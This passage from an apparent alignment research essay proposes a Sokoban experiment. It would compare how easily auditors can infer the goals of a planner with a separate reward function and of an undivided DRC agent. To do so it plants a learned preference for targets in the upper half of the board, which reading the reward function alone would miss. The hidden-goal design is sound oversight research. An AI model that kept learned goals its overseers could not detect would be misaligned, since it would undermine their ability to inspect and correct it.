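The Stockfish problem also affects agents designed with learned dynamics separate from reward. Developers can easily find the search and the reward function in a designed planner, so they can skip one of Wentworth's steps, but the value function and search prior may still be tuned to the old goal.

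### Comparing audits at equal capability

None of these studies compares audits of a separated agent and an undivided agent of equal capability, and such a comparison may not exist yet. Comparing results across studies can't replace it, because a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters and a language model with 70 billion differ in far more than their architecture.

Sokoban would be a convenient first test. Researchers could train a DRC agent and a planner with a separate reward function until both solved the same share of puzzles. Otherwise, the weaker agent would make more mistakes, which could make its goal look harder to identify. Matching them would take some care, since Bush and colleagues report that DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

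The choice of hidden flaw would largely determine the result. If researchers planted a preference for one target in the planner's reward function, the auditors could read it there and the test would be too easy. A fairer test would give both agents the correct reward but put the targets in the upper half of the board in nearly all the training puzzles. Either agent might then learn to favour the upper half. The planner's preference would be in its value function or search prior, so auditors who read only the reward function would miss it.

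Teams that knew nothing about the training puzzles would spend the same amount of time examining each agent's components, then predict its choices in new puzzles with targets in both halves of the board. Other teams would predict the same choices after only watching the agents play. If access to the components improved predictions more for the planner than for the DRC agent, that would be direct evidence that separation makes an agent's goals easier to inspect.
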